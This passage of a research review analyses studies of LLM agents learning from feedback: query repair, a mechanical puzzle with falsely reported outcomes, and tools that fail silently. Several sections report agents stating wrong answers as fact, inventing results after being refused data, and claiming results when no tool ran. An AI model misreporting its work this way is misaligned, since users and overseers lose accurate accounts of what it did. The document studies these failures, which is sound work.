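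The evidence that the two kinds of feedback are equivalent is also fairly imprecise. Prokopiou and colleagues scored 214 queries by two models, rating each from 0 to 1 by how well the returned rows matched the correct ones. They could rule out a difference of more than 0.075 but not one of 0.05. The averages were only 0.200 with hints and 0.219 with raw errors, so a difference of 0.075 would be more than a third of either.

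LAST-CQ's reported recovery rate is 91.7%, but a query counts as recovered if it returns any result. Only about a fifth of the corrected queries matched the right result exactly.

The six models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 1.5 models. Google had retired both Gemini 1.5 models before the retry test, so Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced them, which meant it handled about two thirds of the retries.

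Prokopiou and colleagues cite a separate study with newer models, which supports them only in part. In *CYGNET*, Tomczak (2026) gave five Google models 98 broken Cypher queries and up to three attempts to repair each one. The models repaired an average of 75.1% with the raw database error, 87.6% with a prose description of the error, and 89.0% with the most elaborate format. The step from prose to the elaborate format added little, as Prokopiou and colleagues would expect. But the prose description, which did 12.5 points better than the raw error, also added information from a separate checker, which could include suggested corrections for misspelled names.

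Tomczak attributes most of the differences between formats to whether models wrote their answers in the required form. Gemma 4 31B often didn't, and repaired 44.9% of queries with the raw error and 75.5% with the prose version. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, the figures were 92.9% and 98.0%, a difference of five queries. A repair counted as a success if the new query was valid, even if it answered the wrong question. Invalid queries are also becoming rare for strong models. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 2,348 questions from another benchmark, only 0.6% of its queries failed to run.

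### Two different tests of resampling

Prokopiou and colleagues also tested whether it would work better to use the correction calls to generate extra queries instead. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o could each write three queries per question, and the system kept the first one that returned anything. The overlap between the returned text and the right result was 10.8% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 11.4% lower for GPT-4o than with a single query.

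A lack of feedback can't explain this loss, because the single query had no feedback either. The single query used a temperature of zero, while the extra samples used 0.7, which makes the model's choices more random. The system also had no way to recognise a correct answer. It accepted the first sample for 79% of questions with one model and 91% with the other, so in most cases it replaced the temperature-zero query with a more random one. Prokopiou and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of temperature and selection, and limit their claim to sampling with a weak selector.

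The robot study's setup favored resampling much more than the database study's did. The simulator checked whether the cube had reached the right place, and the model could keep trying until it did, so every lucky success counted. Resampling still recovered 17 points less than any of the three kinds of task advice. In the database study, resampling lost partly because no check distinguished lucky successes from wrong answers. The robot study is therefore better evidence that useful text can help more than extra attempts.

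Only Aphale and Singh tested whether the feedback had to match the failure. In LAST-CQ, both the hints and the raw errors concerned the query that had just failed. A comparable database test would give the agent an error from another query on the same database. An error about a misspelled property might still help by drawing the agent's attention to the schema, but an agent that had called `YEAR()` couldn't learn from it that the function doesn't exist.

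## A mechanical puzzle with falsely reported outcomes

Aphale and Singh sometimes gave their robot model the wrong diagnosis, but they never misled it about whether its program had failed. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had a language model try to solve a mechanical puzzle and sometimes told it that a part had moved when it hadn't, or the reverse. The model solved the puzzle almost three times as often when 40% of these reports were false as when all of them were true.

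An agent that uses the results of its moves to work out how the puzzle is built should do worse when those results are false. This agent did better, which suggests that it was learning little from the true results.

### What a failed move can teach

The Lockbox is a wooden panel with four movable parts, called joints. Two slide and two rotate. Each joint has two positions, and the positions of the other joints determine whether it can move. The agent wins by moving one particular joint, the target. The rule connecting the joints is hidden, so the agent has to infer it from which joints move. Biologists have used similar puzzles to study problem solving in cockatoos, mice and raccoons.

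*A Biologically Inspired Design Principle for Building Robust Robotic Systems* (Li, Zenkri and colleagues, 2024) describes the kinds of locking in an earlier version of the puzzle with five joints. In the hardest kind, a joint blocks one part when it is in its first position and a different part when it is in its second. The agent has to move this joint to release one part, then move it back to release the other.

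The following invented example includes such a joint. Joints A, B and C and the target T all start in position 0. A and C can always move. B can move only while A is in position 1, and T can move only while A is in position 0 and B is in position 1.

| Move | Result | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Try T | Doesn't move | T is locked when every joint is at 0 |
| 2. Try B | Doesn't move | B is locked in this arrangement too |
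| 3. Try A | Moves to 1 | A is free |
| 4. Try B | Moves to 1 | Only A has changed since B failed to move, so A released B |
| 5. Try T | Doesn't move | Moving A and B to 1 isn't enough |
| 6. Try C | Moves to 1 | C is free |
| 7. Try T | Doesn't move | Moving C didn't help |
| 8. Try A | Moves back to 0 | A is still free |
| 9. Try T | Moves | T needed A to return to 0 |

Move 4 is informative because move 2 failed. Without that failure, the agent would learn that B can move but not that A released it. A false report can mislead the agent for the same reason. If the agent read after move 4 that B was still stuck, it would wrongly conclude that A has no effect on B and would probably look for another joint that does.

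### The physical experiment

In the first experiment, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 chose which joint to move and a robot arm moved it. After each move, the model received a colour photograph, a photograph with depth information, or an exact list of the joints' positions. It had up to 20 moves per trial and ten trials with each kind of input.

o1 solved the puzzle in eight of the ten trials with every kind of input. It reached that total within 11 moves with colour photographs and 15 with exact positions, and its overall speed with depth information was in between. But with ten trials per group, these two numbers are just the lengths of the eighth-fastest trial in each group. A difference of four moves between two single trials is weak evidence that perfect information slowed the model down.

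Zenkri and Brock suspected that the photographs helped because the model misread them. To see whether a joint had moved, o1 had to compare two pictures, and it got this wrong on an average of 21.7% of moves with colour photographs and 26.8% with depth information. With exact positions, it got 4.9% wrong, contradicting the text it had just been given. The depth results don't fit the suspicion well, because those trials had the most misreadings and so should have been the fastest if misreadings helped.

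The exact positions contained enough information to solve the puzzle. Zenkri and Brock gave the same positions to a simple program based on how people solve such puzzles, and it solved every trial, reaching 80% success within nine moves. As Li and colleagues describe it, the program first tries every joint and sorts them into free and locked. It then moves the free joints through different combinations of positions, trying the locked joints after each one. Whenever a joint locks or unlocks, the program updates both lists and starts a new round.

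This program came with a method that suits the puzzle, while o1 had to find one, so the comparison is a little unfair. Running the program with false reports too would have been more useful. A single false "didn't move" would put a free joint on the wrong list, so the program should get worse as the noise increases, and the size of the drop would show how much false reports can hurt a solver that relies on outcomes.

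### Inverting the reported outcome

The second experiment was a simulation that used text instead of the photographs and the robot. Zenkri and Brock used GPT-4o, partly because so many trials with o1 would have cost too much. After each move, the software inverted the reported outcome with a fixed probability, without changing the joint's real position. The researchers tested probabilities from 0% to 60% in steps of 10 percentage points, with 30 trials at each level and 210 in total.

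GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%) when all reports were true. When 40% of reports were inverted, it succeeded in about 20 of 30, or about 2.85 times as often. Success fell again at higher noise levels. The 95% interval for the gain is about 21 to 66 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, even though 40% was the best of six noise levels. The location of the peak is much less certain, because each success rate has a margin of roughly 15 points either way, and the smooth rise and fall in the published graph comes from a quadratic curve, which can have only one turning point.

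Reports that are false 40% of the time are only slightly more reliable than coin tosses. To judge from them whether a joint was locked in a given arrangement, an agent would need about 65 reports for the majority to be right 95% of the time. If the limit of 20 moves per trial also applied here, that is more than three times as many reports as a trial could provide. GPT-4o is therefore very unlikely to have solved the puzzle by working out the rule from such reports.

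Zenkri and Brock don't specify whether a joint's true position appeared in the next report. If it did, the agent could have spotted a false report one move later, because a joint it hadn't touched would seem to have moved. The false reports would then have delayed much of the information instead of removing it.

### Did the noise break up loops?

Zenkri and Brock suggest that false reports broke up loops that true reports had kept the agent in. When a joint doesn't move, the puzzle stays as it was, so the model reads almost the same description again and tends to make the same choices. A false report changes the description. Other studies make this explanation plausible. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) notes that language models often explore too little and finds that they are bad at generating random numbers, so noise from outside could supply variety that they can't produce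 themselves. A record of failure doesn't reliably supply that variety. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), models still repeated many of the moves they had just seen fail.

To test the explanation, Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more moves occurred at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials with true reports contained a loop. The rate was lowest at 40% noise, about 26% below the rate with true reports, and rose at higher noise levels. The correlation between loop frequency and success was −0.69.

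A correlation like this would appear even if loops did no harm, because successful trials end sooner and so have fewer moves in which a sequence can recur. If an agent picked one of the four joints at random on every move, some sequence of three would recur in about three quarters of 20-move trials, but in only about 18% of 10-move trials. The higher success rate at 40% noise might therefore have caused the drop in loops, rather than the reverse. Counting loops only in the first ten moves of each trial would largely remove this problem.

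By the same calculation, random choices would produce a loop rate not far below 80% when most trials run to the limit, so the loop rate can't distinguish an agent that is stuck from one that is guessing.

The drop in loops also looks too small to explain the gain. Even if every trial with a loop had failed and every trial without one had succeeded, the change in loop frequency would have raised success by only 26 points, and the observed gain was 43. The gain's interval includes 26, but that assumption is extreme. Something else probably helped as well, or this measure misses the kind of repetition that did the harm.

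A cleaner test would keep every report true and occasionally replace the agent's choice with a random one. If success rose as much as it did with false reports, the false reports would have helped only by adding randomness. Another useful baseline would be an agent that always moves at random. In the invented example above, such an agent would win within 20 moves about 33% of the time. The real puzzle may be easier or harder, but GPT-4o's 23.3% with true reports could well be no better than chance.

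### Other reasons why false reports might help

The false reports clearly changed what GPT-4o did, whereas in Gumaan's small models a false report of success had nearly the same effect as a real error. But a change in behaviour can help even when no loop is involved. At move 8 of the example, the agent has to return A to position 0, which looks like undoing its own progress. If a false report had left it believing that A was still at 0, it might try to move A to 1 and actually move it back to 0. The agent would then have made the right move because it believed the report and had a wrong picture of the puzzle, which is different from having no picture.

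GPT-4o may also have understood the true reports but used them badly. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tested thirteen models on finding the direct causes of an outcome with a fixed budget for observations and experiments. Across 6,727 episodes, poor experimental design accounted for 94.4% of the attributed errors in linear problems and 84.5% in nonlinear ones. Models mostly understood their evidence but failed to collect what they needed. A Lockbox agent with this weakness could draw correct conclusions from its failed moves and still keep choosing moves that reveal nothing new. Noise would help by pushing it into arrangements it hadn't tried.

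People repeat themselves on this puzzle too. In *Human Exploration in Complex Problem-Solving Tasks*, 263 participants solved a virtual version. According to Science of Intelligence's *When problem-solving gets physical*, those using an ordinary mouse often went back to arrangements that had already failed. Participants repeated fewer mistakes when each move took an extra 2.5 seconds, and a device that required real pushing and pulling reduced repetition the most. Repetition may therefore partly reflect how little time and effort a move takes, so it doesn't establish that the solver has learned nothing about the mechanism.

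The search experiment by Zhang and colleagues also gives direct evidence that GPT-4o uses what its tools return. Persistently misleading results ruined its answers, but a single wrong result at the start did much less harm. The Lockbox result probably differs because an agent can find the right sequence of four joints by chance, which it can't do with the answer to an obscure factual question. So the Lockbox result is decent evidence that GPT-4o didn't make good use of true outcomes in this puzzle, but poor evidence that it ignored them.

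### Noisy and false reports with newer models

o1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and Zenkri and Brock accept that their results may not apply to newer models. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests how well agents built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra learn hidden rules from play. Later experiments with noise used other tasks and other kinds of falsehood, so they are only indirect evidence about the Lockbox result.

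*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) reports the most similar pattern. Agents explored a grid to find keys and a door, and noise made them misread some of the squares around them. With moderate noise, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro won more often, while Gemini 3 Flash did worse as the noise increased. Each data point is an average of only five games, so one lucky win adds 20 percentage points. The noise affected the agents' view of the map, while a separate log recorded whether each action had succeeded.

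Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also moved the agent to a fixed square at regular intervals. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when it was moved every ten steps, but it did worse at some longer intervals. These moves involved no false information. If the benefit is real, an interruption can help a fairly recent model explore without deceiving it.

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to the Lockbox, built from 474 games in which a model has to find something hidden by asking questions. In one version, the game answered the second question falsely and corrected the answer on the next turn. This lowered success much more than adding irrelevant text did, in tests with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. Such a drop would be expected if agents build on earlier answers. Because the correction came so soon, though, the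 drop may be due more to the difficulty of revising a belief than to being deceived.

Noise usually worsens agents' performance on ordinary tasks. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) added realistic imperfections to existing benchmarks while keeping the tasks solvable, and accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%.

An agent that reads outcomes well also has to consider that a report may be wrong. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) studies this in a game with two options, one of which pays. When the reported payouts reverse, either the paying option has changed or the reporter has started to lie, and no number of further reports can settle which. Nik Khah therefore gave the models one independently verified result, which can. Qwen2.5-72B caught the lying reporter every time, but it also accused an honest reporter of lying in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed. Qwen2.5-72B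 is an old model, and it had to answer without reasoning first.

A Lockbox agent is in a better position because it can try a joint again, and random false reports eventually contradict each other. In the physical experiment, o1 wrote a short reason for every move. Similar notes from GPT-4o could show whether it ever doubted a report or believed them all.

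## Tools that fail silently or report false success

Zenkri and Brock deliberately misreported outcomes in their puzzle, but ordinary software can mislead an agent by accident. A database may return only half the rows of a table, or a booking system may confirm a change it never saved. In these silent failures, the tool returns no error and its output looks normal. Agents miss them far more often than explicit errors, but some experiments count a miss even when the agent had no evidence that anything was wrong.

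### Why a silent failure is harder to detect

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that had to add up the revenue in a set of records. The tool returned only half the rows, and the agent reported a total of 32,000 when the true total was 48,750.

The agent added the rows correctly, so it could have noticed the problem only by comparing them with something else. Suppose an earlier command had shown 24 orders in the file, and the tool then returned 12. Neither number is suspicious by itself, so the agent would have to recognise that they describe the same file and can't both be right.

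Noticing that a file is missing rows is better evidence that an agent keeps track of its situation than reacting to an error message is. An agent with a fixed script can react to the word "Error" without any idea of what the file should contain.

The evidence is weaker if the agent doubts everything, because it would then catch every silent failure. A test must therefore also measure false alarms. Some corrupted results, such as a negative price, are also easy for an agent to reject without keeping track of what it has seen before.

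### ToolMaze and corruption that common sense can catch

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. It is one of the benchmarks on which Woo and colleagues tested their recovery notes. In each faulty run, a tool fails either explicitly or implicitly, and either temporarily or permanently. An explicit failure returns an error, such as HTTP 503 for a temporary fault or 404 for a permanent one. An implicit failure returns corrupted data in the normal format.

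A language model wrote the corrupted data, with instructions to make the errors detectable by common sense alone. For example, a tool might report ten items but return an empty list, or return Tokyo's weather when the agent had asked for Beijing's. The agent can detect the first error from the tool's output, but it has to compare the output with its request to detect the second.

Recovering from a temporary failure means retrying or taking another route. After a permanent failure, the agent should take another route, or stop if there is none. The table shows the percentage of failures from which agents recovered, averaged over nine models that included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt in these runs included a warning that tools might fail.

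| Type of failure | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81 | 38 |
| Corrupted data | 28 | 18 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the average 37-point gap between the two rows to agents trusting tool outputs too much. This is plausible for temporary failures, because the agents only had to call the tool again, and they usually did so after an explicit error. Permanent failures are harder to interpret. In one run, a model recognised that the data was corrupted but went on to the next tool when it should have stopped. ToolMaze counts this as a failure to recover and does not measure detection separately.

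The warning told agents to check that values were reasonable and that no fields were missing. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 55% of temporary corruptions, up from 8% without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 30%, up from 5%. These models could evidently detect much of the corruption, but without the warning they either didn't look for it or noticed it and carried on. Better detection doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because the warning also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's recovery from explicit temporary errors, from 60% to 91%.

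Zhu and colleagues also write that complex tasks trap agents in loops of trial and error, but they don't report how often agents repeated a call. They measure wasted effort with a recovery cost, which for a successful run is

$$\text{cost} = 1 - \frac{\text{fewest calls needed}}{\text{calls made}}$$

The cost metric is 0.5 for an agent that needs four calls and makes eight, and 1 for any failed run, however few calls the agent made. Its average was above 0.7 for permanent corruption, but most of those runs failed, so it would have been high even if no agent had repeated itself.

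### Detection, recovery and repetition in Loud/Quiet

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured detection separately. The benchmark, Loud/Quiet, adds one fault per run to 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Three of the four possible faults return an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. The fourth silently corrupts the tool's result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list, but leaves the real data intact. Kraishan tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

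To measure detection, a judge model used the tool's result and the agent's next message to classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It also classified successful calls in runs without a fault, to measure the rate of false alarms. The judge agreed with a human on 86% of a sample. An agent counted as recovered if it left the simulated services in the same state as a run of the same model without a fault.

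| Condition (% of runs) | Detected | Recovered | Three or more calls in a row to one tool | The same, with identical arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8 | 63.3 | – | – |
| Timeout | 91.6 | 59.6 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Missing tool | 91.2 | 39.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2 | 59.2 | 17.6 | 1.8 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8 | 60.4 | 22.2 | 0.8 |

The 58.8% for silent corruption includes some false alarms. If the agents would have objected to 26.8% of these results even without the corruption, then the corruption led them to object to (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the rest. The same calculation for explicit errors gives about 88%.

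The agents objected to corrupted results about twice as often as to sound ones, so Kraishan's conclusion that agents respond to the error channel and not to the content of results is too strong. Some of the corrupted results were also probably impossible to catch. An agent can notice that a fuel level is higher than the tank's capacity, but a share price that is 20% too high may not contradict anything it has seen. Kraishan doesn't report how many of the corrupted results the agents could have caught.

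This may also explain why a reminder helped in ToolMaze but not here. Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and their detection rate for silent corruption went from 60.6% to 59.6%. ToolMaze's corruption was meant to be obvious, so checking was more likely to reveal it.

Silent corruption hardly changed the recovery rate, but that rate doesn't measure what the agent told the user. An agent that reads a wrong fuel level and passes it on to the user can still leave every service in the right state.

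In up to 22.2% of runs, agents called one tool at least three times in a row after the fault. This isn't evidence that they were stuck in loops, because they almost always changed the arguments, and some tasks may need several calls to the same tool. Kraishan gives no figure for runs without a fault, so it isn't clear how much of the repetition the faults caused. The rate was highest after silent corruption, which agents detected least often, so at least some of the repetition was probably ordinary work.

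The reasoning models treated results as a problem 9.3 points less often than the ordinary versions but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery was about the same. However, the detection measure depends on what the agent writes, so a model that notices a problem and works around it without mentioning it would count as having missed it.

### Believing a false result and inventing a missing one

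Kaynar and colleagues graded the agents' final answers against known correct ones. Their 30 tasks used real files and databases and a local web server. The tests covered nine kinds of fault, including locked databases, refused permissions and truncated results. For each model, the table gives the percentage of its 525 faulted runs that ended in each way.

| Model | Wrong answer stated as fact | No result claimed | Correct |
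|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but it stated wrong answers more than three times as often. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Truncated results led to wrong answers in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% for refused permissions.

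Kaynar and colleagues call all these wrong answers fabrications, but the term covers two different failures. The agent that reported 32,000 treated an incomplete result as complete, whereas an agent that can't open a file and still states a total has invented it. Woo and colleagues' coding agents also invented results when they wrote result files after a service had refused them the data.

In one experiment, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool call fail in three ways and left the rest of the task unchanged. This helps to distinguish agents that believe a tool's false report from agents that invent a result themselves.

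| What the tool returned | Correct (%) | Wrong answer stated as fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0 | 35.2 |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 60.5 | 16.0 |

The 19-point gap between partial and unavailable data is a rough estimate of how often plausible data misled the agents. The 16% may include both invented answers and ordinary mistakes by agents that found another source. Kaynar and colleagues don't report how often the agents gave wrong answers when nothing had failed, which would help separate the two.

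When a prompt told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value, wrong answers after refused permissions fell from 15% to 6%, but wrong answers after truncated results went from 38% to 40%. This is what we would expect if agents sometimes invent an answer when they know data is missing, but mostly take a truncated result to be complete and so don't see that the instruction applies.

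Written reasoning seems to help agents notice truncated results. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning, wrong answers after truncated results rose from 38% to 52%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models object less often, because an agent that avoids a problem without mentioning it still gets credit when its final answer is graded.

Kaynar and colleagues also argue that repeated retries don't cause agents to fabricate answers. Wrong answers were most common (20.7%) among runs with at most one retry of a visibly failing call, and least common (7.0%) among runs with three or more. But a truncated result never visibly fails, so all runs with that fault fall into the low-retry group. When the tool refused access, 11% to 15% of runs gave wrong answers, however many times the agent retried. The number of retries therefore probably matters much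 less than the kind of fault.

Truncated results can also get past an automatic check. Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model to supervise the agent, along with code that compared the agent's answer with the tool outputs. Wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for truncated results. The supervisor ran only after an error appeared, so it did nothing in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The code also had little to detect, because an answer such as 32,000 follows from the rows the tool returned.

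An agent can also report a result when no tool has run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found this in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This was largely due to the harness. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs that commercial models completed without any tool running. The open model Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. The commercial models made up a result before any tool could fail, so their behaviour is little evidence of how agents respond to failure.

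### When an injected fault is a fair test

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what an experimenter can conclude when an agent acts on an injected fault. In one example, an agent tries to change a passenger's flight. The tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged, which the agent can discover by reading the reservation again. In one run, the agent tells the passenger that the flight has changed and reads the reservation only afterwards. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first and still tells the passenger that the flight has changed. The agent makes the same false statement in both runs, but disregards evidence against it only in the second.

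To separate these cases, the benchmark records two moments. T<sub>E</sub> is the step by which the agent has received enough evidence to contradict the false result, and T<sub>S</sub> is the step at which it first uses the affected fact. The claim that an agent relied on a false result despite contrary evidence requires

$$T_E < T_S$$

The evidence also has to come from a source at least as reliable as the false result and concern the same thing. For example, a shop's list of shirt colours doesn't contradict a wrong colour in a customer's order until the agent knows which version the customer bought.

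SSCBench includes only faults that an agent could have exposed with ordinary tool calls before using the false information. In 44 of 1,191 faulted runs, the agent relied on the false result and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent relied on the result in only 17 of these runs, so counting all 44 as cases of ignored evidence would overstate the number by a factor of 2.6. The agent may still be at fault in the other 27 because it could have checked earlier, but failing to check is a different weakness from ignoring the evidence a check turns up.

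A run can't show how an agent handles a fault if the fault never reaches the agent. Kraishan excluded such runs, but Kaynar and colleagues kept them. In 101 of their 324 runs with truncated results, the agent either never made the targeted call or made one whose output the fault couldn't change. If none of those 101 runs ended in a wrong answer, the rate of wrong answers in the remaining runs, where the agent did receive damaged data, was about 56%, not 38%.

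In Gurram's experiment, the software changed one argument in an agent's first tool call after the agent had written it, such as London to Manchester, and the agent received a normal result for the wrong query. This raised the error rate by an average of 22.0 percentage points across seven models, and by 44.7 points among runs in which every call ran without an error. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of the 175 runs where its call would have been changed, so its rise of only 0.6 points can't be fairly compared with the other models' results.

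A fair test also needs a task in which detecting the fault changes what the agent should do. If the agent only has to pass on a number, it may make the same calls whether or not it detects that the number is wrong, and a score based on the final state of the services won't reflect the difference. The flight example is better, because an agent that detects the failed change should try again or tell the passenger.

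A stricter version of this test could show every agent the reservation right after the tool reports success, with the new flight in half the runs and the old flight in the other half. An agent that only looks for errors would confirm the change in every run, while one that compares the reservation with the tool's report would confirm it only when the new flight was there.
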